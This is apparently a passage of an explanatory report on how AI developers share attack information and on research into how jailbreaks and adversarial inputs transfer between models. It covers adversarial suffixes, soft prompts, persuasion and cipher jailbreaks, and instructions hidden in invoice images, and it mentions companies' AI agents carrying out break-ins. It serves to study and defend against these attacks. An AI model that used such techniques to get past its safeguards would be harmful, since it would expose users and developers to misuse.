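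In the Forum's terms, SAFE is a mixture. It has the fixed triggers and deadlines of incident reporting, but companies would join voluntarily and report to the exchange, and government agencies would only observe. Companies would get no formal legal protection for what they disclose. Nvidia's Julien Soriano told Axios that there had been very little pushback, but agreeing with a draft is much easier for a company than handing over the logs of a break-in by its own agent.

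SAFE still appears to be a draft. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced on 14 September that the alliance was joining it. The Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open*, which already carries the foundation's name, still lists SAFE as a request for comments. Techzine's *Open Secure AI Alliance moves to the Linux Foundation* also describes SAFE in the future tense.

Membership may be the larger obstacle. The alliance has more than 100 members, including Microsoft, Mistral and Hugging Face, but Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026) reports that Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI are not among them. According to The Straits Times, these are the four companies that have disclosed break-ins by their own AI. When a questioner suggested that members might not share with rivals, Nvidia's Mark Weatherford said that success depended on the participants and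 pointed to how many there were. That does not really answer the objection, since an alliance can have many members and still receive very few reports.

### Two government projects with confusing names

An information sharing and analysis centre, or ISAC, is a hub through which companies in one sector, such as finance or water, exchange warnings about attacks. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI-ISAC, to be led by the Department of Homeland Security. In February 2026, Nick Andersen of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) described the project as "a pre-decisional memo" and said he knew of no launch date, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. A private body also uses the name AI-ISAC, but joining it does not give a developer a place in the government's exchange.

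Andersen said the government did not want to duplicate what private companies already had. IT-ISAC, the existing hub for information technology companies, goes further in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* and argues that no new centre is necessary. It compares AI to phishing and malware, which attackers also use and which have no centres of their own. Existing hubs already discuss AI threats, and each has expertise in its own sector.

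This argument is fairly strong for attacks that people carry out with AI. A bank that receives a convincing fake voice message should probably hear about it from other banks. The argument is much weaker for attacks on AI models. One developer of an image classifier may work in medicine and another in retail, and neither sector's hub would necessarily connect them. IT-ISAC also has an interest in the answer, since a new centre could compete with it.

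Companies can also send information directly to CISA. In January 2025, the agency's partnership with industry, the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, published an *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, which explains how AI developers and users can voluntarily share information about vulnerabilities and incidents with CISA and with one another.

Gold Eagle, which the US government launched in July 2026, is a clearinghouse for flaws in open-source software and in the systems of critical infrastructure companies. Its connection to AI is that AI models now find such flaws very quickly. Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* reports that the team behind OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, used to receive about nine security reports and enquiries a month and now receives roughly 70. In October, according to MeriTalk, CISA's Jay Gazlay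 said Gold Eagle was preparing for hundreds of thousands of cases, which AI would sort on arrival.

A chatbot jailbreak is therefore outside Gold Eagle's purpose, although an AI model may well have discovered every flaw the program does cover. The invoice developer might still benefit if the clearinghouse sped up a patch for an image library in her product. However, Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, reports that experts consider the government's promises overblown, but that the program could help organisations decide what to patch first. Gazlay himself said that most vulnerabilities can safely be ignored, and that he wants proof of a flaw's impact before he tells anybody to act.

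### When one flaw affects several developers

In coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a flaw tells the companies that can repair it, gives them time to do so, and then publishes. When many products contain the same faulty library, a neutral coordinator, such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, can contact the suppliers and arrange a common publication date. A jailbreak can also affect models from many companies, but no list of components shows which ones.

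A researcher who finds a flaw that affects several companies' models currently has to work out whom to tell and file a separate report with each company. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that reporting a flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more of filling in forms. FLARE-AI, their common reporting form, is meant to reduce this to one submission. The reporter answers six required questions and up to 30 optional ones, and the form shows only those that apply to the case. It then suggests developers, coordinators and incident databases, and the reporter chooses which of them should receive the report.

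For now, FLARE-AI is a demonstration. When it was released in July 2026, only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly. For the rest, it gives the reporter a list of recipients and a file to send. This saves some typing, but a form can only partly solve the harder problems of disclosing a flaw to several companies.

**Whom to notify.** Whether an attack on one system works on another depends on the attack and the two models. Zhu and colleagues justify wide distribution by saying that it likely will, which is too strong as a general rule. If a researcher has tested a jailbreak on only one company's model and reports it to twelve companies, she is guessing that it affects the other eleven. She could first notify the companies whose models she has shown to be vulnerable, then those that built on the same base model, and ask a coordinator about the rest. If the base model's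 weights are public, even its developer may not know who has built on it.

Every additional recipient also makes a leak more likely. If each company independently has a 98% chance of keeping the report secret, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98¹², or about 22%, with twelve recipients and about 64% with fifty. The 98% figure is invented, but the calculation shows why a researcher can't tell everyone who might be affected and still count on secrecy.

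Researchers who find a software vulnerability often give the developer 90 days to fix it before they publish, or publish sooner if the patch is ready. A jailbreak may never have a complete patch. Companies also respond at different speeds. One may block the prompt on its hosted chatbot within a day, while another has already released weights that it can't recall. Setting a fixed date prevents the slowest company from delaying publication indefinitely. The researcher can also publish in stages. She might first describe the technique and the affected models, then release the exact wording later or only to people she has vetted.

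Each company can verify a report by testing its own model, and is usually the only one that can see what its filters did, but it also has a reason to find nothing wrong. In one ATLAS case study, researchers at Lumia reported stolen login tokens to three companies, and none accepted the problem as its own vulnerability to fix. For a jailbreak, a coordinator could get comparable results by running the same prompt on every affected model, with the same number of attempts and the same standard for success. The coordinator would need access to the models and permission to attack them.

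In 2025, Longpre and colleagues proposed a central organisation that would coordinate reports and sort them by urgency. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) summarises the proposal, which also includes a standard report, rewards for people who find flaws, and legal wording that developers can adopt to protect good-faith research. FLARE-AI is a first version of the report and of some of the coordination. The legal wording matters at least as much for sharing vulnerability data between developers. A researcher who has found a jailbreak on one chatbot has to attack other companies' chatbots to learn whether they share it, and she needs each company's permission to do this without legal risk. Without that permission, she may reasonably test only the first model, leaving the other companies unsure whether theirs have the same flaw.

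### The argument for keeping details private

Many people in the field think that attack details should stay inside private channels. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Publishing the details of an attack helps attackers.
2. Flaws in AI models are slow to fix, so attackers can use the details for a long time.
3. The people who need the details for defence can get them privately.
4. Therefore, developers and researchers should share the details privately and publish at most a general description.

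Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe's 2020 paper *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* is the best-known source for the reasoning behind the first two premises. Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether a publication helps attackers or defenders more. The answer depends partly on whether attackers would have found the same thing anyway and whether an adequate defence exists. They accept that publishing software vulnerabilities often favours defenders, but argue that nobody should assume the same of AI research. They cover the misuse of AI research in general, not only jailbreaks, and do not conclude that secrecy is always right.

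The first premise is true of some details but not others. A working prompt saves an attacker time, but if it has been on social media for a week, keeping it out of a catalogue mostly keeps it from defenders. Zhu and colleagues say that many jailbreaks end up on social media because people can't find the right place to report them. The premise is more convincing when an attack took months of expert work to develop and nobody else seems to have found it.

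The second premise is the strongest. In ordinary software, publishing a vulnerability puts pressure on a company to release a patch, which makes the published details much less useful to attackers. If a company can only lower a jailbreak's success rate from 30% to 10%, the published prompt still works for anyone willing to try more times. But defenders can protect their products while the model is being repaired. The invoice developer can't quickly retrain her model to ignore white text on a white background, but if somebody tells her that data gets out when her product loads images from unknown addresses, she can block those images the same afternoon.

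The premise about private channels is the weakest of the three. The Forum's agreement connects six companies. Thousands of other developers use similar models, including models built on weights that some of those companies released, and they have no comparable exchange. If the details stay among the six, the large companies can test for an attack and train against it, while the invoice developer reads only that "a method using text in images" poses a high risk. She could spend weeks guessing the method, when the original image would let her run twenty attempts in a morning.

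Outside researchers need details of real attacks to test defences and to check whether a company's repair worked. Without those details, they have to rely on the company's own account, as readers of the Forum's progress report do. And if researchers cannot compare attacks on different models, nobody outside the private exchange can say which model types share a flaw, which is what a developer of another model wants to know.

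The argument for secrecy works for a working artifact when the harm could be severe, no partial defence exists, and the affected developers are few and known. It does not justify hiding the general technique, or the fact that a particular product leaks data through image addresses. In intermediate cases, vetted access is better than full secrecy or full publication. Mozilla's 0DIN already publishes summaries widely and shares full prompts selectively. An exchange could admit small developers and independent researchers on similar terms, though somebody would have to pay for the vetting.

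### Why companies withhold information

Even a company inside an exchange may prefer to free-ride, using other members' findings without sharing its own. Suppose that each of six members has one finding, which is worth 1 unit to each of the other five, and that its owner loses 2 units by writing it up and disclosing it. If all six share, each gains 5 − 2 = 3 units. A member that withholds its finding while the others share gains 5. Each member is 2 units better off withholding, whatever the others do, but if all six withhold, each gains 0 instead of 3.

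The example leaves out some reasons to share. A company may benefit when its competitors are secure, because a scandal at one can damage trust in all of them. Members who deal with one another for years can also stop helping those who never contribute. Such members are fairly easy to notice among six companies but much harder to notice in an alliance of more than 100, so SAFE would probably need fixed duties or a minimum contribution.

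Liability is another reason, because a report that describes a flaw is also evidence that the company knew about it, and a customer who is later harmed may use it in court. CNA notes that AI companies often disclosed their agents' break-ins weeks or months afterwards, and in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them. Fear of lawsuits may not have caused those delays, but SAFE offers no legal protection, so it gives companies no reason to disclose sooner.

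Competition law can also discourage companies from talking, because competitors that meet to discuss their products may appear to be agreeing to compete less. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* describes a lawsuit that accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of agreeing to lower the quality of their products and improve them more slowly. Six companies agreed in the White House Accord, signed in September 2026, to meet regularly to set safety standards. The Center for AI Safety suggests that this might in effect serve as the antitrust waiver that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for.

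That may be too hopeful, because a voluntary accord can't change competition law or bind a private plaintiff. The lawsuit also concerns an alleged agreement about the pace of development, which is very different from sending a competitor a malicious prompt. Companies sharing attack information face less legal risk if they keep the subject narrow and limit what recipients may do with it, as the Forum's agreement does.

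### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act

US companies already have legal protection for sharing part of this information. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects them from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share indicators of cyber threats with the federal government or each other. It also protects some defensive monitoring that might otherwise break wiretapping rules. The Act is separate from the agency CISA, which has the same initials.

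The Act predates chatbots, and how much of an AI exchange it covers is unclear. Its definition of a cyber threat indicator includes methods of defeating a security control, and it defines such controls by whether they protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of an information system or its data. Prompt injection that leaks a customer's files fits this definition well. A jailbreak that gets dangerous instructions out of a chatbot is a harder case, because the system may still be working and its data may be safe. A finding that a model can help make a biological weapon seems to fall outside the definition.

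Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, an exchange for security companies, takes a similar view. He told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that one could make a good argument that the existing definitions cover much of what AI needs. He would still like Congress to add new ones, such as one for distillation attacks, in which somebody trains a model on another model's outputs.

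The Act's long-term authority ended with the 2025 fiscal year, and Congress has since extended it only briefly, through government funding bills. It has lapsed twice, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* that the latest extension runs until 11 December 2026.

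A long-term renewal has support in both parties, but Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, has blocked it. He wants an amendment that would stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. In November, 35 industry groups were urging Congress to act (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections*). They want the protections to last through 2035 and hope to attach them to the annual defence bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*).

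At the end of November the Act was still in force, but Congress had not decided what would follow. CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* reported on 30 November that another stopgap funding bill appeared inevitable. Earlier stopgap bills extended the Act, so another short extension is plausible, but a funding bill does not renew it automatically.

Daniel has not seen much change in how established members share information during the uncertainty, but he thinks it may have discouraged organisations that were thinking of starting. If he is right, the uncertainty mainly harms new arrangements, and nearly every exchange for information about attacks on AI models is new.

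## What it means for an attack to transfer

An attack transfers when an input that succeeded on one model (the source model) also succeeds, unchanged, on another (the target model). If the invoice developer takes a jailbreak from a record and rewrites it until it works on her model, she has used the record to find a new attack. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, make the same distinction between direct attacks, built on the model under test, and transfer attacks, built on a different one. The transfer rate is the share of successful attacks on the source model that also succeed on the target.

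### Universal attacks, shared weaknesses and reusable techniques

Many text jailbreaks consist of a harmful request followed by a suffix, a short string of apparent nonsense that a program has computed to make the model comply. A suffix is universal if it works for many different requests, but it may work on only one model. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) call success on other requests intra-model transfer and success on other models inter-model transfer. Some of their suffixes failed on the request they were meant for but worked on others. Anyone reading a record that describes a jailbreak as universal should check whether the word refers to requests or to models.

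Two models share a weakness if they fail in the same way, even when no single input works on both. Suppose one model gives forbidden instructions when the request is disguised as a scene in a play, and another does so when it is disguised as an exam question. Neither prompt works on the other model, but both developers have to teach their models to recognise disguised harmful requests. Very different jailbreaks can also work for the same reason within a single model. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, derived a correction to a model's internal activity from one class of jailbreaks and found that it also weakened jailbreaks of quite different classes.

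A technique is reusable if it works again when someone redoes it for a new model. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear example of a reusable technique whose products do not transfer. The technique computes "soft prompts", which are sequences of numbers fed directly into a language model in place of words. It could jailbreak the model it was run on, with varying success, but the finished soft prompts mostly did nothing on independently developed models. A developer who tested only the finished prompts would wrongly conclude that her model was safe from the technique.

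### A worked example

Suppose a tester runs the same 100 attacks on models A and B. Of these, 40 succeed on A, 20 on B and 15 on both.

| | Succeeds on B | Fails on B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds on A | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Fails on A | 5 | 55 | 60 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The transfer rate from A to B is 15/40, or 37.5%. From B to A it is 15/20, or 75%. Both rates describe the same table, so a transfer rate means little without its direction.

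A transfer rate also means little without the base rate, the share of all the attacks that succeed on the target. B's base rate is 20%, and success on A raises the chance of success on B to 37.5%. A's base rate is 40%, and success on B raises the chance of success on A to 75%. Both are increases by a factor of 1.875, which is the share of attacks that succeed on both models divided by the product of the two base rates (0.15 / (0.4 × 0.2)). This factor is always the same in both directions, so the gap between 37.5% and 75% comes entirely from A being easier to attack. If B's base rate were 90%, a transfer rate of 90% from A to B would show no connection between the models.

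The most useful comparison for B's developer may be with the attacks that failed on A. Of those 60, 5 (about 8%) work on B, so an attack that succeeded on A is 4.5 times as likely to work on B as one that failed. That is a good reason to test the successful attacks first, but testing only those would miss a quarter of the attacks that work on B.

Real models show the same asymmetry. Ball and colleagues found that suffixes computed on Llama 3.2 transferred better to a model from Alibaba's Qwen family than suffixes computed on Qwen did to Llama. They describe Llama as better aligned than Qwen. Reusing a suffix for a different request on the same model also worked more often on Qwen than on Llama, so Qwen's weakness as a target probably explains at least part of the difference.

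They left out requests that a model answers without any suffix, another precaution that transfer studies need. If B would have answered 6 of the 15 shared requests anyway, the attack caused at most 9 successes out of 40, and the transfer rate falls to 22.5%.

### How samples and judges change the rate

The table treats every attack as a plain success or failure, but many jailbreaks work only some of the time. Suppose a jailbreak works three times in ten on both A and B. If the tester tries it ten times on A and once on B, she will almost always see it succeed at least once on A, but only 30% of the time on B. With many such jailbreaks, she would record a transfer rate of about 30% between two equally vulnerable models. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this kind of mistake to a medical trial that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another.

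How much extra attempts matter also depends on temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. In a test with 100 harmful prompts, Chouldechova and colleagues found that the average success rate of a single attempt stayed mostly flat until the highest temperatures, while the success rates of individual prompts became much more varied. Repeated attempts succeed on more prompts only if some prompts work occasionally, rather than always or never, so a record should give the temperature along with the number of attempts.

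A person or program also has to judge whether each response counts as a success. A crude judge searches for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts any response without one as a success. If a small model gets a request in a cipher it can't decode, it may reply with gibberish, which the crude judge will count as a jailbreak. In the invented example, a judge that wrongly passed 10 of the 25 attacks that work only on A would raise the measured transfer rate to B from 37.5% to 62.5%.

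Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, ran into this problem and report that weaker judges significantly overestimate transfer. They used a judge that compares each response with the original harmful request and gives a score from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully helpful with the harmful request). For every input they collected ten responses and calculated two quantities from the scores s₁ to s₁₀:

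- strength = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₀) / 10
- success = the largest of s₁, s₂, …, s₁₀

An input with nine scores of 0 and one of 0.9 has a strength of 0.09 and a success of 0.9. An input that scores 0.6 every time has 0.6 on both measures. If the threshold for success is 0.5, both inputs count as successes, though most people who tried the first one would see the model refuse. The maximum is relevant to an attacker who can keep trying, while the mean describes a typical attempt. The maximum also tends to rise as testers collect more responses, so a success score based on ten responses isn't comparable with one based on a hundred.

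The difference between the two is large in practice. For nearly one prompt in five, Angell and colleagues got both a 0 and a 1 among the ten responses. Sampling only one response to such a prompt could have shown either complete failure or complete success.

### Predicting which jailbreaks transfer

Angell and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether a jailbreak's results on one model predict its results on another. They tested 20 models with openly available weights from three families (Llama, Qwen and Google's Gemma), ranging from 500 million to 70 billion parameters. They combined 313 harmful requests with 33 jailbreak strategies, such as role-play, persuasion and ciphers, to make 10,329 inputs. They collected ten responses to each input from each model, about two million in total. Because every model received the same inputs, any model could be the source and any other the target,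 which makes 20 × 19 = 380 ordered pairs.

The researchers measured the similarity of two models with 10,000 ordinary, harmless instructions. As a model processes a prompt, each layer of its network turns the prompt into a long list of numbers, called a representation. For each prompt, the researchers took the representation from about four-fifths of the way through each model's layers and found the 100 other prompts with the closest representations. Similarity is the number of pairings between a prompt and a close neighbour that appear in both models, divided by the number that appear in at least one.

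With four prompts and one nearest neighbour each, the calculation looks like this:

| Prompt | Nearest neighbour in model A | Nearest neighbour in model B |
|---|---|---|
| Bread recipe | Cake recipe | Cake recipe |
| Cake recipe | Bread recipe | Bread recipe |
| Computer program | Poem | Cake recipe |
| Poem | Cake recipe | Cake recipe |

The models agree on three links and each has one of its own, making five different links in total, so the similarity is 3/5 = 0.6. The measure works even if one model's lists have 2,048 numbers and the other's have 8,192, because it only compares which prompts are neighbours. In the real study, two models with randomly chosen neighbours would score about 0.005. Angell and colleagues rarely saw values above 0.5, the score of two models that agree on two-thirds of their links.

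For each pair, they then measured how well a jailbreak's strength on the source model predicts whether it succeeds on the target, using AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen jailbreak that succeeded on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen one that failed. For example, if two jailbreaks with source strengths of 0.8 and 0.4 succeed on the target and two with strengths of 0.5 and 0.1 fail, there are four possible comparisons. The successful jailbreak is stronger in all of them except 0.4 against 0.5, so the AUROC is 0.75. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect prediction.

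Source strength predicted success better when the two models were more similar. No pair with high similarity had a low AUROC, but some dissimilar pairs had a high one. The relationship was considerably tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters. A developer whose model closely resembles the source therefore has good reason to start with the jailbreaks that were strongest there. But she can't dismiss a record just because the source is unlike her model, since the measure provides little information in those cases.

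### How much the study shows

The main result is a correlation. Models from one family tend to have similar training data, safety training and representations, and any of these could make them fail on the same prompts. Angell and colleagues also found that jailbreaks transferred better after they deliberately made one model more similar to another, which supports similarity being a cause. It can't be the only cause, because it would not easily explain the dissimilar pairs with a high AUROC.

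AUROC also does not measure how many attacks transfer. If only 1% of the inputs succeed against a well-defended model, and those are consistently the ones that were strongest on the source model, the AUROC will be close to 1 although nearly every attack fails. The study also averaged the AUROC over both directions, because its similarity measure has no direction. This averaging hides any asymmetry of the kind found between Llama and Qwen.

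The tighter result for large models is based on only six of the 20 models, the ones with at least 14 billion parameters. These six make 15 distinct pairs, and three of them are 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama. The authors also chose the layer at four-fifths depth because it predicted transfer best, so the relationship may be somewhat weaker for models that weren't used to make that choice.

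All 20 models have open weights, handle only text and use the same broad architecture. The measure also requires access to each model's internal representations, so the invoice developer could compare her model with a Llama model but not with another company's hosted chatbot. Many published jailbreaks come from hosted chatbots.

The title of the conference version, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, makes a stronger claim than the original title. This version adds that persona jailbreaks transfer far more often than cipher jailbreaks, and attributes this to natural language using what models have in common while ciphers rely on each model's quirks. That may be right, but part of the difference could arise simply because a cipher only works on a model that can decode it, and the smallest models in the study probably often couldn't.

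### Explanations from image classifiers

Researchers were trying to explain transfer years before anyone jailbroke a chatbot, mostly by studying adversarial examples for image classifiers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas et al., 2019) gives one influential explanation. A classifier learns whatever helps it predict the right label, including faint patterns that people don't notice. These "non-robust features" are useful on ordinary images, but a small change to an image can make them indicate the wrong label. Because the patterns are in the data, two classifiers trained on different samples of similar images will often learn the same ones. An image that fools one classifier by altering a shared pattern will then fool the other.

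To test this, they trained several architectures on data in which only non-robust features were useful. The better an architecture did on ordinary test images after this training, the more often adversarial examples from another model transferred to classifiers of that architecture. If this explanation is right, shared training data can matter more than shared design.

Transfer can also be described geometrically, by how closely the two models' gradients align. A model's gradient is the direction in which a small change to the input increases its error fastest. If an attacker moves an image a short distance along the source model's gradient, the target's error rises by roughly cos θ times the most that a change of that size could cause, where θ is the angle between the two gradients. At 60 degrees the attack is about half as effective as one made for the target, and at 90 degrees it has almost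 no effect. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018), Demontis and colleagues measured this alignment for classifiers that tell handwritten eights from nines. They found that attacks on two models changed the images in more similar ways when the models' gradients were more closely aligned.

Researchers also study transfer through decision boundaries, where a classifier switches from one label to another. *Generating Adversarial Examples with Controllable Non-transferability* (2020) cites earlier work for the idea that different architectures can learn similar boundaries. A review, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), describes a study in which two models' boundaries were, on average, closer to each other than to the inputs. Suppose an image is 10 units from model A's boundary and 11 from model B's in the same direction. A change of 10.5 units in that direction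 fools only A, but a change of 12 fools both. An attack that barely crosses the source model's boundary is therefore less likely to transfer than one that goes well past it, which fits the finding that stronger jailbreaks transfer better.

Training can weaken the alignment between different models' gradients. *Analyzing and Improving Representations with the Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss* (2019) describes classifiers trained to mix different classes together in their internal representations. The gradients of two such classifiers no longer lined up. An attacker with full access could still fool each one, but it was harder to find input changes that worked on both. Their developers would have gained some protection from attack inputs made for other models, but not from an attacker who applied the same technique directly to theirs.

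Adversarial training, in which a model learns to resist attacks by training on attacked inputs, has the opposite effect. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that classifiers trained this way were sensitive in similar regions of the image, even across architectures, and that attacks transferred better among them than among standard classifiers. A simple attack worked about as well on the adversarially trained classifiers as the strongest method designed for transfer. This doesn't fit well with the idea of shared non-robust features, which suggests that standard classifiers should also have much in common. The two papers measured different things, so neither refutes the other. Even so, developers who all adopt the same defence may share the vulnerabilities it leaves.

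### Explanations for language models

Researchers can examine a language model's internal activity when a jailbreak works. Ball and colleagues used the "refusal direction", which is the average difference between a model's internal activity on harmful requests and on harmless ones. They computed 10,000 jailbreak suffixes for each of four models and measured how far each suffix pushed the model's activity away from refusal. In all four models, suffixes that pushed further tended to succeed more on other requests to the same model. Similarity in meaning between two requests only weakly predicted whether a suffix for one would work on the other.

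The evidence is thinner for transfer between models. When suffixes were transferred from Llama 3.2 to Qwen, those that pushed Qwen's activity further from refusal were again more likely to work. From Qwen to Llama 3.2, so few suffixes succeeded that the analysis found no significant effects. Developers also have to measure the push on the target model, so it helps explain transfer after a test but doesn't replace the test.

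Gupta and colleagues give a more general account based on where the attack enters the model. A data-space attack changes the input itself, such as the words of a prompt. A representation-space attack, such as a soft prompt, changes the numbers inside the network. They argue that data-space attacks can transfer because separately trained models learn to respond to the same inputs in similar ways, while representation-space attacks usually don't transfer because each model represents information internally in its own way.

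They prove this for a simple case. One model turns an input *x* into a representation φ(*x*) and computes its output as *w* · φ(*x*), where *w* is a fixed list of weights. A second model rotates both the representation and the weights, so it gives the same output for every input. Any change to *x* therefore affects both models equally, and a data-space attack transfers perfectly. But if an attacker adds the same numbers δ to both internal representations, the first model's output changes by *w* · δ and the second's by *w* · *Q*δ, where *Q* is the rotation between them. For a random rotation, the second change is as likely to hinder the attacker as to help, and it is usually tiny. With representations of 4,096 numbers, its average size is about 1.2% of the effect on the first model.

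The same reasoning implies that attacks in representation space should transfer between models whose representations are aligned. To test this, Gupta and colleagues further trained one Llama model on three different datasets and saved 13 versions. The representations of any two versions pointed in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine above 0.9, and soft prompts transferred consistently between them. For independently developed models, the average cosine was below 0.05. They acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a rotation and that their soft prompts were unstable. Even so, the result suggests a risk for anyone who builds on a public base model, because an attack that depends on the model's representations may still work after further training.

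This account and the claim that jailbreaks transfer because of shared representations seem to conflict mostly because they concern different things. The neighbour measure that Angell and colleagues used ignores rotation, so it would give the two models in the proof a perfect similarity score of 1. A text jailbreak would transfer perfectly between them, as that score suggests, but a soft prompt would almost certainly fail. A developer who uses similarity as a guide therefore needs a measure that suits the kind of attack.

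Images are harder to classify. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, a later version of the work by Gupta and colleagues, argues that a picture acts like an attack in representation space because each model converts images into internal numbers in its own way, whereas text enters through a shared tokenizer (the program that splits text into pieces). "Shared" is imprecise, since model families often have different tokenizers, but the words themselves are the same for every model. If the argument is right, a pattern of image noise computed on another model is unlikely to work on the invoice model. An instruction printed legibly on an invoice might still transfer because, although it reaches the model as an image, it works through the words the model reads.

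## Adversarial inputs across image, language and multimodal models

Adversarial inputs transfer often between image classifiers and unevenly between language models. In a test of more than 40 models that read images and answer in text, attacks computed on the pixels hardly transferred between models. These studies used different test sets, judges and numbers of attempts, so transfer rates are safer to compare within a study than across studies.

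### Image classifiers

Researchers first noticed in image classifiers that alterations computed for one model often worked on others, an effect called transfer. Ball and colleagues trace the discovery to Szegedy and colleagues, whose paper first appeared in 2013, and to Papernot and colleagues, who in 2016 compared models built with different learning techniques. Because of transfer, an attacker could prepare images on a substitute model and use them against the target without having its weights. Over the following decade, researchers saw transfer across many architectures and training methods, and also in speech recognition.

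In 2025, Gupta and colleagues tested which attacks transfer between image classifiers. They made changes of several sizes to either the image or the network's activations at the first, fifth, seventh or ninth layer. The altered images also fooled other classifiers, but activation changes computed for one network had little or no effect in another. Any transfer of these changes was strongest at the first layer, the one closest to the image.

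An outsider who can only upload pictures can't change the numbers inside a hosted classifier, so the internal attacks pose little practical threat. They are more useful as a clue to why models that combine images and text behave differently. For the developer of an ordinary classifier, the lesson is to test it on images altered using other developers' models, even when those models have a different architecture.

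### Finished prompts and repeated methods

Early results suggested that jailbreaks transfer easily too. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which jailbreaks computed on the open-weight language models Vicuna and Guanaco succeeded more than 45% of the time on GPT-4 and Claude 1, and more than 85% of the time on GPT-3.5.

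*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of attacks, running 13 jailbreak methods with 200 harmful requests on ten language models released between 2023 and 2025. It also tried prompts made on four of these models, unchanged, on three others: Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.2 3B. The table gives the results for seven methods.

| Method | Average success when run on each of ten models | Average success of finished prompts on three other models | Average transfer ratio |
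|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Adaptive (prompts tuned using the model's output probabilities) | 58% | 43% | 0.46 |
| PAP (persuasion) | 49% | 36% | 0.90 |
| ReNeLLM (request disguised as another task) | 67% | 32% | 0.43 |
| ActorBreaker (gradual conversation) | 61% | 31% | 0.62 |
| DrAttack (request split into parts) | 26% | 11% | 2.62 |
| GPTFuzzer (variations on templates) | 52% | 8% | 0.31 |
| CipherChat (ciphers) | 27% | 4% | 0.14 |

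The best finished prompts worked on other models 43% of the time on average, and the worst almost never did. GPTFuzzer succeeded about half the time when the researchers ran it on each model, but only 8% of the prompts it had already produced worked on other models. As with the soft prompts described earlier, the failure of finished prompts is weak evidence of how a model would do against the method itself. The two columns cover different target models, which may account for part of the gap.

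Persuasion attacks lost much less of their effectiveness than cipher attacks did. This fits the earlier finding about persona and cipher jailbreaks, and the smaller models may again have been unable to read the ciphers.

### What the 43% measures

Xu and colleagues calculated their figure of 43% from every prompt made on the source model, including those that had failed there, so it is not a transfer rate in the sense used earlier. In the example of models A and B, their measure would give B's base rate of 20% instead of 37.5%.

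Their transfer ratio is the success rate on the target divided by the success rate on the source. In the example, where 40% of the attacks succeeded on A, the ratio is 20/40, or 0.5. The ratio can be very high for attacks that rarely work. DrAttack has an average ratio of 2.62, although only 11% of its finished prompts succeeded. One likely reason is that it succeeded in only 2.5% of attempts on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the source models. If 10% of the prompts made on Claude worked on another model, the ratio for that pair would be 4.

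Ratios above 1 suggest to Xu and colleagues that a prompt can fail against the well-defended model it was written for and still get past a weaker one. If they are right, developers of weaker models could learn from failed attacks on stronger ones. Catalogues mostly record successful attacks, so records of failed ones tend to stay with whoever ran the test. Sharing failed prompts would be less risky for a company's own product than sharing successful ones, but not for other companies' products.

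### How concentrated an attack's success is

Xu and colleagues also measured whether each method's success was concentrated on a few models. Their concentration index borrows a formula that economists use to measure how far a few firms dominate a market. If a method's success rates on *N* models are α₁ to α_N, the index is

CIPA = (α₁/S)² + (α₂/S)² + … + (α_N/S)², where S = α₁ + α₂ + … + α_N.

A method that works equally well on all ten models scores 0.10, and a method that works on only one scores 1. All 13 methods scored between 0.11 and 0.16, so by this measure even the most concentrated method's successes were spread widely across the models.

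That impression is partly misleading. LLM-Adaptive and CipherChat both score 0.16, but their results differ. LLM-Adaptive succeeded in at least 91% of attempts on six of the models and in at most 5% on the other four, while CipherChat's success rates ranged from 0.5% to 68% with no such clear split. The index depends only on how a method's successes are divided among the models, so doubling every success rate would leave it unchanged. A developer would learn more from the ten separate rates, especially if she can tell which of the ten models most resembles her own.

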